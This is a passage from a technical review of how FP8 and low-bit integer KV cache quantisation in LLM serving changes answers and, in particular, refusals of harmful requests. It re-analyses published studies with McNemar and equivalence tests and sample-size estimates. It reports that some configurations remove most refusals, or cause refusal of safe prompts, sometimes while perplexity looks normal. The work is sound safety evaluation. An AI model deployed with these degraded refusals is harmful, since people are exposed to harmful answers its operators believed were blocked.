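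None of the seven exact features changed detectably more answers than reordering did. The FP8 cache changed about twice as many answers as reordering, a difference of 1.65 percentage points, and as many as FP8 weights did. Its accuracy barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Compared with one reference run, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong.

With vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, both noise floors fell to zero, and all seven exact features reproduced every reference text token for token. The FP8 cache still flipped 3.91% of answers (3.28–4.53%) and FP8 weights flipped 3.43% (2.83–4.06%), so these flips must come from the lower precision. The kernels slowed the reference by about 4% in this test.

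The gap between FP8's effect and serving noise depends heavily on the task. On MATH-500, where answers can run to 4,096 tokens, the FP8 cache flipped 6.6% of results, but reordering alone flipped about 6%. On MMLU, where answers are short, the FP8 cache flipped 2.6%, compared with about 0.4% for reordering. Refusals may behave more like MMLU answers, since the first few words often determine whether the model refuses, but Rane did not test harmful prompts.

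Flips from ordinary noise were concentrated in answers where the model had often been nearly undecided between two tokens. The frequency of these near-ties predicted FP8 flips less well, because FP8 also changed answers where the margin between the top two tokens was moderate. This is consistent with the fact that errors in FP8 keys can change an attention weight much more than a change in the last digit of a 16-bit sum can.

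Rane tested only one small model and ran each changed setting once per type of kernel. Rane doesn't name the attention kernel or the FP8 scales, so the result could apply to storage-only quantisation or to FP8 attention.

The noise floor is uncertain. One pair of Rane's restarts differed on 25 graded answers, and another pair differed on 62. When Rane used the pair with 25 differences as the floor and compared the remaining restart with it, a pass-or-fail rule for serving changes rejected an unchanged server. Rane recommends at least three reference runs.

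Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, encountered the same problem with quantised weights. They tested two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose from fixed options instead of writing text. Across three starts of the larger model with 4-bit weights, the three pairs differed on 4, 22 and 22 of 2,400 decisions. FP8 weights changed 51 decisions on the smaller model and 39 on the larger, while restarts in BF16 or FP8 changed between 0 and 5.

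### Testing whether flips favour one direction

A flip rate measures how many outcomes changed, but not whether the model became better or worse, or more or less likely to refuse. McNemar's exact test compares the number of flips in each direction, excluding prompts with the same outcome in both configurations.

If a change has no systematic effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. Pure noise fits this assumption, because two restarts of the same server are interchangeable. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed flips:

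p = 2 × P(X ≤ smaller count)

Here X is the number of heads in as many tosses as there are flips. If the counts are equal, p is 1.

Suppose that with an FP8 cache a model answers 50 prompts it used to refuse and refuses 44 it used to answer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 61% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a shift. If instead 13 prompts change from refusal to answer and none change the other way, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.00024, which is strong evidence of a shift even though far fewer prompts changed.

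The conditional flip rate can hide this difference because it covers only prompts that the model refused with a 16-bit cache. Suppose the model in the first example had refused 600 of 1,000 prompts with that cache. Its conditional flip rate would be 50/600, or 8.3%, but the total number of refusals would fall only from 600 to 594 because 44 other prompts became refusals.

Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two models with FP8 weights on their full set of 31,275 questions. On the smaller model, 193 decisions became wrong and 129 became right (p ≈ 0.0004). On the larger model, 241 became wrong and 208 became right (p ≈ 0.13). FP8 therefore made the smaller model slightly less accurate, while the larger model's flips could easily have split that way by chance.

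The test assumes that flips are independent. Ten paraphrases of one harmful request may all flip together, and would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A significant result shows only that two runs differ, so a careful choice of reference run still matters.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

McNemar's test can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 threshold with five or fewer flips. Even if all five go the same way, the p-value is 0.0625. On a set of 100 prompts, a model could therefore lose five refusals and gain none, a drop of five percentage points, without the difference being statistically significant.

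In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is an unacceptably large change rather than no change. The researcher first chooses the largest acceptable change, such as 3 points in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then checks whether the data rule out both a drop and a rise of that size. They do if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −3 and +3 points.

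If b prompts flip one way and c the other among n prompts, the net change is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n. The number of prompts matters here, although it had no effect on McNemar's p-value:

| Flips | Prompts | McNemar's p | Net change (points) | 90% interval (points) | Within ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 44 | 400 | 0.61 | 1.5 | −2.5 to 5.5 | Not shown |
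| 50 against 44 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.6 | −1.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| 13 against 0 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.9 | Yes |

The results from 400 prompts are consistent with both no change and a five-point drop in refusals. The 13 against 0 result is a real shift, but it is smaller than 3 points.

Rane used an equivalence margin of one point for accuracy. The FP8 cache met it with default kernels, where the interval ran from −0.37 to +0.63 points. With batch-invariant kernels the interval ran from −1.02 to +0.11, and its lower end fell just outside the margin, so equivalence was not shown for those kernels.

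*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) applied both tests to refusals and other safety behaviour in three older models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one comparison, speculative decoding flipped only two to four grades among 953 prompts per model, too few for McNemar's test to detect a difference. Kadadekar therefore also tested for equivalence within 3 points, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. In the other two, both on general-knowledge or science questions, the scores were identical, but the formula for the interval failed.

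The same study gives a rough idea of how much noise affects safety grades. A stricter form of speculative decoding changed the text of 267 of 2,859 answers. It changed the safety grades of 10 of the 1,404 answers to safety prompts, or about 0.7%. That rate is lower than in Rane's test, which used a different model and had much longer answers.

### How many prompts a refusal test needs

The standard error of the net change is about √(f/n), where f is the flip rate in both directions combined and n the number of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change d must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

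n ≈ 7.84 × f / d²

For a 3-point change in refusals, d is 0.03. If 10% of prompts flip, for example 6.5% from refusal to answer and 3.5% the other way, the test needs about 870 prompts. A flip rate of 5% reduces this to about 440, and a rate of 20% raises it to about 1,740. McNemar's exact test is slightly less sensitive than this approximation, so it is prudent to add 5 to 10% more prompts.

Showing equivalence within 3 points takes somewhat more data: about 950 prompts for an 80% chance of success, assuming a 10% flip rate and no true change. Kadadekar's direct test of refusals used only 100 prompts. At the same flip rate, changes smaller than about 9 points would be hard to detect with that many prompts.

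## Refusals in simulations of low-precision caches

The broadest test of refusals with a low-precision cache is a simulation that used integers instead of FP8. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the keys and values of eleven open-weight models to between 8 and 2 bits. The models kept nearly all their refusals of plainly harmful requests at 8 bits, but every model lost about half or more at 2 bits. The models have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.

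### How the sweep worked

For each token in each layer, the simulation took the range from the smallest to the largest key coordinate, divided it into equal steps and rounded every coordinate to the nearest step. It treated the values in the same way. With b bits, the step size is

(largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1)

If a token's key coordinates run from −4 to 4, the rounding steps are 0.03 wide at 8 bits, 0.53 at 4 bits and 2.7 at 2 bits. After rounding, the simulation converted the numbers back and computed attention in 16 bits, as storage-only quantisation does. Unlike most servers, it rounded keys before applying RoPE. It also used the rounded copies during prefill, so rounding could change the first token of an answer.

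The 1,894 prompts came from five sets. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (320) contain harmful requests. XSTest (450) mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, and IFEval (541) tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Xu and colleagues wrote the other 63. The models used greedy decoding with no system prompt and stopped after 256 tokens.

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 answers and agreed on 95% of them. WildGuard matched their final labels on 94% of the sample.

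The main measure is the conditional flip rate:

prompts refused at 16 bits and answered at b bits / prompts refused at 16 bits

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, refused 515 AdvBench prompts at 16 bits and answered 465 of those at 4 bits, a conditional flip rate of 90.3%.

### Refusals lost at each bit-width

These are the AdvBench results for five of the models:

| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Flip rate, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
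|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

At 8 bits, the rates of lost refusals for all eleven models were between 0 and 3.2%, and five models lost none. The 8-bit rates on HarmBench were higher, from 0.5% for Qwen2.5-72B to 10.0% for Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral lost 12 of 120 refusals, and the published rates imply that it also gained 8.

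Xu and colleagues report no flip rate between two 16-bit runs on these harmful prompts, so it is unclear how many of the 8-bit flips come from rounding. Many may occur on prompts where the model was about equally likely to refuse or comply. The four models that refused the fewest HarmBench prompts at 16 bits also had the four highest flip rates at 8 bits.

A test with a system prompt supports this explanation. When Xu and colleagues told Mistral-7B to refuse harmful requests, its 4-bit flip rate on AdvBench fell from 15.2% to 0.6%. The published figures imply that the instruction raised its 16-bit refusals from 328 prompts to about 512, and that only three of those flipped. So 4-bit rounding changed few of Mistral's refusals once the model refused almost every prompt in the set. The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's 4-bit rate only from 90.3% to 79.9%, and at 2 bits it raised the rates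 of four models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The ranking of the models may not hold for their successors. Among the small models in the table, Gemma lost the fewest refusals at 4 bits and Qwen by far the most. In *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, localbench tested newer versions and found that Gemma was sensitive to 8-bit and 4-bit integer caches but Qwen was not. That comparison measured KL divergence, not refusals, and used llama.cpp, which spreads out large values by rotating keys and values before rounding them.

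### Whether perplexity gives a warning

Xu and colleagues argue that a low-precision cache can remove refusals "silently", while perplexity looks normal. Their main example is Mistral-7B at 4 bits, which lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals while its perplexity rose only 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37.

However, Mistral-7B also gained refusals. It refused 328 prompts at 16 bits and 322 at 4 bits, and since it lost 50 refusals, it must have gained 44. Rounding therefore changed the outcome for 18% of the prompts, but the refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, and McNemar's test gives no evidence of an overall shift (p = 0.61). The 50 new harmful answers still matter to an operator who relies on those refusals.

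The same calculation for other models gives mixed results. The numbers of gained refusals below follow from the published rates:

| Model and bit-width | Perplexity relative to 16 bits | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03× | 50 | 44 | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 bits | 1.35× | 56 | 58 | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 4 bits | 1.03× | 26 | 8 | 91.9% → 88.5% |
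| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26× | 96 | 6 | 91.9% → 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.8× | 8 | 25 | 93.1% → 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 9.1× | 252 | 12 | 93.8% → 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6,900× | 465 | 2 | 99.0% → 10.0% |

Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits is a better example than Mistral-7B of a model losing refusals with little change in perplexity. Significantly more of its responses flipped from refusal to compliance than the reverse (p ≈ 0.003), and its perplexity also rose by only 3%. But its refusal rate fell by just 3.5 points, and a 3% rise in perplexity is still about three times the largest that Zhang measured with an FP8 cache on models that tolerate the format.

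Large losses were easy to detect. Whenever a model lost more than a quarter of its AdvBench refusals, its perplexity was at least 4.9 times the 16-bit value. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity failed before most refusals did. At 6 bits it had already risen from 6.5 to 1,803, yet the model still refused 13 of the 18 direct harmful requests in the authors' own set that it had refused at 16 bits. (The paper's text describes 1,803 as a multiple of the baseline, but its table of perplexities shows that this is the perplexity itself.)

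Perplexity can also rise without a loss of refusals. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity nearly quintupled, but WildGuard classified more of its responses as refusals than before. An operator could therefore use perplexity to notice the severe failures in this sweep, but not to estimate how many refusals a model had lost.

Averages can hide failures on individual requests in other tasks as well. *RAVEL-KV* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) reduced the cache of the same Mistral model by keeping fewer tokens instead of rounding the cached values. On long-document tasks, 16% of the compressed runs lost more quality than the study's tolerance allowed.

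### Over-refusal and broken text

On XSTest, very low precision made models refuse safe prompts and answer unsafe ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the 250 safe prompts, up from 2.0% at 16 bits, and lost 54.9% of its refusals on the 200 unsafe ones. All eleven models showed both effects at 2 bits. At 4 bits, the refusal rate on safe prompts changed by at most 2 percentage points in ten of the models, but rose from 4.8% to 97.2% in the other, Qwen2.5-7B.

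Xu and colleagues conclude that models lose the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but this doesn't fully explain the Qwen results. A model that had only lost this ability would refuse all requests at similar rates. According to WildGuard, the 4-bit Qwen model refused 97% of the safe XSTest prompts, but only 40% of the unsafe ones it had refused at 16 bits and 10% of AdvBench.

More likely, much of the text was broken and WildGuard labelled it differently depending on the prompt. The classifier may count meaningless text as a refusal after a harmless question, because it doesn't help, and as compliance after a harmful request, because it contains no refusal. Qwen's perplexity of about 45,000 at 4 bits makes broken text plausible.

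The human labels seem to contradict this. Under the annotators' rubric, an answer counts as compliance only if it gives usable harmful help, and garbled text counts as a refusal. With these labels, Xu and colleagues report a flip rate of 90.5% for 4-bit Qwen, almost the same as WildGuard's 90.3%. If that figure is right, most of the flipped answers were coherent enough to be harmful.

But the human sample is too small to establish such rates directly. It contained 200 answers from four models, including pairs of 16-bit and low-precision answers, so it covered only about 100 prompts if all the answers were paired. Measuring the human-labelled flip rate of 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B would take about 100 refused prompts from that model alone, so the published human rates must involve some extrapolation.

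A second classifier provides better evidence that some of Qwen's answers were harmful. Llama-Guard-3 rated another 200 answers, including 65 that WildGuard had labelled as compliance, and rated all but seven of those 65 unsafe. Since 38 of the 65 came from Qwen, Llama-Guard-3 must have rated at least 31 of Qwen's answers unsafe. However, it also saw the harmful prompts, which could have influenced its ratings of unclear text.

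Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate of 1.7% at 3 bits is probably too low, because WildGuard counted some garbled answers as refusals. Xu and colleagues found 16 prompts that the model answered fluently at 3 bits when they rounded only the keys, but answered with garbled text when they rounded the values too. The garbled answers averaged 76 characters and had a perplexity of 15.2 under the 16-bit model, compared with 1,137 characters and 2.7 for the fluent answers.

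The same perplexity check on Qwen's 465 flipped answers would help show how many were readable. Without it, the 90.3% is best understood as the share of refusals that disappeared, not the share that became usable harmful answers.

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes two ways quantisation can damage a model. Its computation may still work but less precisely, or it may break down altogether. Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits and most models at 2 bits seem to break down, so that refusals fail along with almost everything else.

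### Instruction following

Xu and colleagues ran IFEval only on Qwen2.5-7B. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 69.5% at 16 bits to 59.9% at 8 bits, 31.1% at 7 bits and 16.8% at 6 bits. The share barely changed between 6 and 4 bits.

Part of the drop at 8 bits may be noise. When Xu and colleagues reran the 16-bit model in a separate session, it scored 64.0%, 5.5 points below the first run. The 8-bit score is about 10 points below the first 16-bit run and 4 below the second. Individual results changed more than the average, with 87 prompts going from pass to fail and 35 from fail to pass.

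At the same precision, Qwen lost only one of its 515 AdvBench refusals, and its HarmBench flip rate was 3.5%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests were therefore not the first behaviour to fail in this model, and an instruction-following test would have shown the problem earlier than AdvBench did.

### Seeds, sampling and context length

Xu and colleagues describe the lost refusals as deterministic. They ran eight combinations of model and bit-width with three random seeds and got identical results on all 63 of their own prompts. But greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so changing the seed should not affect the results. The test also did not cover restarts or changes in batching.

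Results do seem to have varied between runs, because the paper's tables list different flip rates for what appears to be the same configuration. For Mistral-Small-24B at 2 bits on AdvBench, the rates are 41.6%, 46.2%, 47.1% and 50.0%. For Mixtral-8x7B at 4 bits, they range from 10.2% to 12.5%. Differences of this size would not affect the conclusion that 2-bit rounding destroys most refusals, but they are larger than most of the AdvBench flip rates at 8 bits.

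The main results also held with random sampling. At a temperature of 0.6, the average flip rate over three seeds was 89.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15.6% for Mistral-7B at 4 bits, close to the greedy results. Gemma-2-9B's rate at 2 bits fell from 91.8% to 87.2%. The percentages for Mistral are consistent with a comparison against the greedy 16-bit run. Without a sampled 16-bit run as a control, the test cannot show how many of Mistral's flips sampling alone would cause.

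To test longer contexts, Xu and colleagues placed 512 to 8,192 tokens of harmless encyclopedia-style text before 100 AdvBench prompts. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate stayed between 91% and 100%. Mistral-7B's ranged from 1.5% to 13.8% with no steady trend, but each rate was based on only about 63 refusals. Longer prompts did not clearly make the problem worse. The test did not reach the contexts of 100,000 tokens or more where some FP8 caches lose accuracy. It also did not include long conversations in which a user keeps pressing for an answer.

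In a small test of 12 scripted conversations that built up to a harmful request, 4-bit rounding removed six of Qwen2.5-7B's eight refusals and none of Mistral-7B's six. The test was too small to show whether long conversations increase the risk. Doubling the maximum answer length to 512 tokens changed none of the labels on 50 AdvBench prompts.

### Why the integer results do not predict FP8

Integer steps are even and FP8 steps are not, so the two formats differ most when a key has an outlier channel:

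| Coordinate to store | Step, 8-bit integers | Step, 4-bit integers | Step, E4M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1, in a key running from −4 to 4 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.125 |
| Near 1, in a key running from −100 to 150 | 0.98 | 16.7 | 0.125 |
| Near 150, in the same key | 0.98 | 16.7 | 16 |

In the key without an outlier, E4M3 is about as precise near 1 as a 6-bit integer. In the other key, E4M3 is as coarse as a 4-bit integer in the outlier channel but as fine as an 11-bit integer near 1. No single integer width therefore matches an FP8 cache. Xu and colleagues estimate that E5M2 has an effective precision of roughly 3 to 4 bits, but an E5M2 cache will not necessarily lose as many refusals as a 3-bit or 4-bit integer cache.

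The damage from 4-bit integer caching depends on the quantisation method. When Xu and colleagues replaced their simple rounding with KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale, Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate at 4 bits fell from 90.3% to 13.8%. The rate fell even though the cache's mean squared error rose from 0.59 to 0.78, so the location of the errors matters as well as their size. At 2 bits, KIVI reduced Gemma-2-9B's flip rate from 91.8% to 2.9%. Simple per-token rounding to 4 bits clearly breaks Qwen2.5-7B. Xia, Wu and colleagues state in *Kitty* that 4-bit cache quantisation preserves accuracy, which may be true of carefully designed methods.

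The sweep's 8-bit results may also understate how much FP8 changes refusals in models with large key outliers, because E4M3 is much coarser than 8-bit integers in the outlier channel.

Xu and colleagues compared formats directly in one small test, storing Qwen2.5-7B's keys and values in real low-precision formats on an AMD GPU. The model refused all 19 direct harmful requests with a 16-bit cache. It lost one refusal with 8-bit integers, three with a form of E4M3 and all 19 with 4-bit integers. The difference between one and three could easily be chance, although it is in the direction expected from the step sizes. The same model also lost more refusals with FP8 in their vLLM test, which used 100 AdvBench prompts, than in the 8-bit integer simulation.

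## Refusals with an FP8 cache in real serving software

Two studies have measured refusals in vLLM with an FP8 cache, and in both a Qwen2.5 model lost some of its refusals with E4M3. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost 7% of its refusals with E4M3 and 30% with E5M2. Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, tested E4M3 on three smaller models and found no significant effect on their safety scores, although the Qwen2.5 model among them lost 6% of its refusals on AdvBench. All four models date from 2024 and have at most about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

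### Qwen2.5-7B on a consumer GPU

Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in vLLM 0.13.0 on an RTX 3090 and sent it 100 AdvBench prompts with each cache format. The numbers of gained refusals below follow from their published totals:

| Cache | Refused | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | McNemar's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 99 | – | – | – |
| E4M3 | 93 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| E5M2 | 69 | 30 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

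The E5M2 loss is far too large to be chance. The E4M3 result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, mainly because the sample is small. Detecting a six-point change at this flip rate takes about 175 prompts, so the full AdvBench set of 520 would probably have shown whether the E4M3 change is real.

Xu and colleagues describe E5M2 as a standard deployment setting, but vLLM uses it only if the operator selects it by name. They published only counts for this test, so it's unclear how many of the 30 new answers gave usable harmful help. Some may have been broken text, which their classifier can mistake for compliance when the request is harmful.

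In their small test on an AMD MI300X GPU, FP8 lost 3 of 19 refusals and gained none, which is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.25). Each channel had its own scale, fitted to its largest value, so FP8 did not clip any keys or values. If the three flips were not chance, rounding within the format's range caused them. That would fit the key-bias problem in older Qwen models, which better scales do not fix.

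### Three small models and five phases

Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B in vLLM 0.19.1 on a laptop with an RTX 4080. The weights stayed in FP16, the temperature was 0 and the FP8 format was E4M3. The study collected 24,054 answers in five phases:

| Phase | What changed | Models | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (FP16 baseline) | All three | 3,009 |
| 2 | FP8 cache | All three | 3,009 |
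| 3 | Cache format and context length | Llama only | 4,000 |
| 4 | Cache format and batch size | Llama only | 12,036 |
| 5 | Cache format, in five-turn conversations | Llama only | 2,000 |

In each of the first two phases, every model answered the same 1,003 prompts. Of these, 485 were multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a science test. The other 518 were used for the safety score, but only 270 of them were harmful requests. Of those, 100 came from AdvBench, 50 were based on JailbreakBench, and 120 were "many-shot" prompts, which contain repeated unsafe examples meant to make a model less likely to refuse. The remaining 248 safety prompts tested social bias and truthfulness.

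The main results compare phases 1 and 2:

| Model | Safety outcomes, worse / better | p | Safety change (points) | Equivalent within 3 points? | Knowledge answers, lost / gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17 / 16 | 1.00 | −0.4 | Yes | 13 / 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 / 14 | 0.60 | −0.6 | Yes | 14 / 6 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45 / 35 | 0.31 | −3.1 | Not shown | 70 / 37 | 0.002 |

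None of the safety shifts is significant. The pooled odds ratio for safety across the three models is 1.05, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.23, where 1 means no difference. Kadadekar therefore calls the study a null result but advises operators to test their own models before switching to FP8.

Qwen's result is more worrying than that label suggests, because the 90% interval for its safety change, −5.9 to −0.3 points, lies entirely below zero. The figures are not fully consistent, since 45 flips for the worse and 35 for the better make a net loss of 1.9 points, not 3.1. Half marks on the truthfulness questions may explain part of the difference. With a loss of 1.9 points, the interval would be about −4.8 to +0.9, which still doesn't show equivalence within 3 points. Across all five phases, 9 of 22 equivalence tests passed.

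Qwen also lost 70 correct answers and gained 37, a drop of 6.8 points. Most of the net loss came from ARC-Challenge, where its score fell from 74.0% to 61.5%. The loss is very likely real. Kadadekar lists chance as a possible explanation because one of six tests was significant, but the p-value is still about 0.01 after multiplying by six, and Zhang found that the same model fails at maths with an FP8 cache in vLLM. An operator running an ordinary benchmark would have seen a problem in this case.

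### Longer contexts, larger batches and conversations

If rounding errors built up along the context, the gap between FP16 and FP8 should widen as the prompt gets longer. Kadadekar tested this by placing up to 2,048 tokens of harmless text before 250 safety prompts. These are the safety scores:

| Added text (tokens) | Llama-3.2-1B, FP16 | Llama-3.2-1B, FP8 | Llama-3.2-3B, FP16 | Llama-3.2-3B, FP8 |
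|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 45.6% | 46.4% | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| 512 | 40.4% | 43.4% | 71.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,024 | 36.6% | 37.4% | 67.8% | 72.6% |
| 2,048 | 33.2% | 33.6% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The gap shows no significant trend with the length of the added text in either model (p = 0.97 and 0.54). The added text mattered more than the cache format. Increasing it from 256 to 2,048 tokens lowered the 1B model's score by about 12 points with either cache and raised the 3B model's by about 10. But 2,048 tokens is short by current standards, and the FP8 losses on long-context retrieval appeared at 100,000 tokens or more.

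Batch size made even less difference. Processing four or eight requests at a time instead of one changed the safety score by less than 0.6 points with either cache, and the cache format again had no detectable influence (p = 0.98 and 0.998). With this many prompts, however, the context and batch tests could not reliably detect differences between formats smaller than about 6 to 8 points.

In the conversation test, four harmless turns preceded a harmful request. Llama-3.2-1B replied safely in 97 of 100 conversations with FP16 and in 93 with FP8. Five replies became unsafe and one became safe (p = 0.22). Llama-3.2-3B had no flips, although zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test client resent the whole conversation with every request, so the result doesn't show what happens when a server keeps the same rounded cache from turn to turn.

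The biggest gap in these three phases is that Kadadekar ran them only on the Llama models, which had shown almost no effect in phase 2, and left out Qwen.

### Direct requests considered separately

Combining the tasks into one safety score obscured a one-sided shift from refusing to answering on two of Kadadekar's tasks. On AdvBench, FP8 turned six of Qwen's refusals into answers and none of its answers into refusals. On the JailbreakBench prompts the split was 7 to 0. Qwen flipped far more often on the many-shot prompts, but in both directions (15 to 17), and on the bias questions the split was 13 to 11.

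For AdvBench and JailbreakBench combined, 150 prompts in all, the counts are:

| Model | Refused with FP16 | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | McNemar's exact p | Change in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 | +4.0 (+0.2 to +7.8) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 112 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.0 (−3.1 to +3.1) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135 | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 | −8.7 (−12.6 to −4.7) |

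Taken separately, Qwen's 6 to 0 and 7 to 0 splits have p-values of 0.03 and 0.016.

These p-values overstate the evidence because the comparison of the two direct-request sets was chosen after seeing the data. Kadadekar's planned test covered all five safety tasks. A harsh correction is to multiply the p-value by 93, the number of ways to choose one of the three models and one or more of its five safety tasks. This gives 0.02, which is still significant but only moderate evidence.

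An earlier, independent test by Xu and colleagues is another reason to look at this combination. They used E4M3 on a Qwen2.5 model with AdvBench prompts, and the model lost 7 of 99 refusals. Kadadekar's smaller Qwen model lost 6 of 98.

Qwen's flips all went from refusal to answer, but this does not prove that FP8 pushes it towards compliance. The number of flips was similar in all three models (12, 8 and 13). With FP16, Qwen had refused 135 of the 150 requests, leaving only 15 answers that could become refusals, so even errors with no preferred direction would mostly have removed refusals. If those 15 answers had flipped at the same rate as the refusals, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none changed. An operator loses the refusals either way, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause.

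The Llama results are fairly reassuring despite the small sample. Based on the intervals, FP8 is unlikely to have lowered either model's refusal rate on direct requests by more than about 3 points, and the 1B model refused slightly more often with FP8.

### Whether the flips are real

Neither study repeated its 16-bit run to measure how many refusals change without FP8. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), also by Kadadekar, partly fills this gap by testing whether safety labels change when the server groups requests differently. On the same three models as in the FP8 test, which have 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of safety labels changed. In an extension to 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%.

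With the FP8 cache, 145 of 1,554 safety outcomes (9.3%) changed, far more than differences in batching alone could explain. Kadadekar's 16-bit scores also exactly matched those from earlier projects in 34 of 36 comparisons on the same tasks. Scores can match even when individual outcomes flip, if the flips cancel out, but this many matches make large run-to-run noise on this laptop unlikely.

Scoring errors are a more serious worry. Kadadekar detected refusals by matching text patterns, which can miss a refusal in unfamiliar words. As a cross-check, the language model Gemma 3 12B labeled the same answers, with no indication of which cache had produced them. The two methods agreed on 75% of the safety labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on AdvBench (90%) and JailbreakBench (79%). Even so, the 10%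 disagreement on AdvBench is larger than the six-point change in Qwen's refusals on that benchmark.

In the batching study, Kadadekar read 63 apparent flips by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as a reworded refusal scored as a flip. If the same share applied to Qwen's 13 lost refusals, only three or four would be real, and a 4 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.13.

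That is probably too pessimistic. A reworded refusal can start matching a pattern as easily as it can stop, so mistakes about wording should occur in both directions. For all 13 to be mistakes in the same direction, FP8 would have to make Qwen phrase its refusals in ways that the patterns miss. Xu and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of text patterns and found a similar rate of loss on the larger model. Reading the 13 pairs of answers would take a few minutes and remove most of the doubt.

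Kadadekar published the FP8 report independently, and its summaries contain some mistakes. In one passage, Kadadekar counts eight task results that moved by at least 3 points, seven of them for the worse, but the tables contain ten, including three improvements. The p-value for the overall direction of flips is corrected from 0.13 to 0.24 in the main text but is still 0.13 in the conclusions. Kadadekar also treats the power analysis as proof that the tests could have detected a 3-point effect, but the smallest detectable changes listed in the report range from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

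For the direct requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the flips match the change in the refusal rate in all six combinations of model and task, but for the many-shot prompts they match in only one model out of three. The 13 to 0 split comes from the direct requests, where the data are more consistent, but somebody else should repeat the test before operators rely on it.

### Conflict or agreement

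The two studies' results differ mostly because they average over different models and prompts. Xu and colleagues served one model, from a group with a known weakness, and measured one kind of prompt. Kadadekar pooled results from three models on a mix of harmful requests, bias questions and truthfulness questions. Both studies found a loss of 6 to 7% where they overlap, on Qwen2.5 models with AdvBench prompts and an E4M3 cache.

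The simplest interpretation is that the risk shown so far is specific to small Qwen2.5 models rather than general to FP8 caches. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 9.6% of its refusals of direct requests. The Llama models lost 3.3% and 3.6%, and gained at least as many refusals as they lost. Qwen2.5-1.5B also lost benchmark accuracy, as expected if FP8 damages its attention calculation and so degrades its output in general, including refusals.

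But results from two model families are weak evidence that the problem is specific to one of them. Xu and colleagues did not serve a Llama, Gemma or Mistral model with an FP8 cache. Mistral-7B would be a good candidate, because it lost refusals in their 4-bit simulation without any sign of a general breakdown. The pattern may not extend to every Qwen2.5 model either. The 72B version kept all its AdvBench refusals at 8 bits in the same simulations, although these used integers, which represent large outliers more accurately than FP8 does.

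### A puzzle about the hardware

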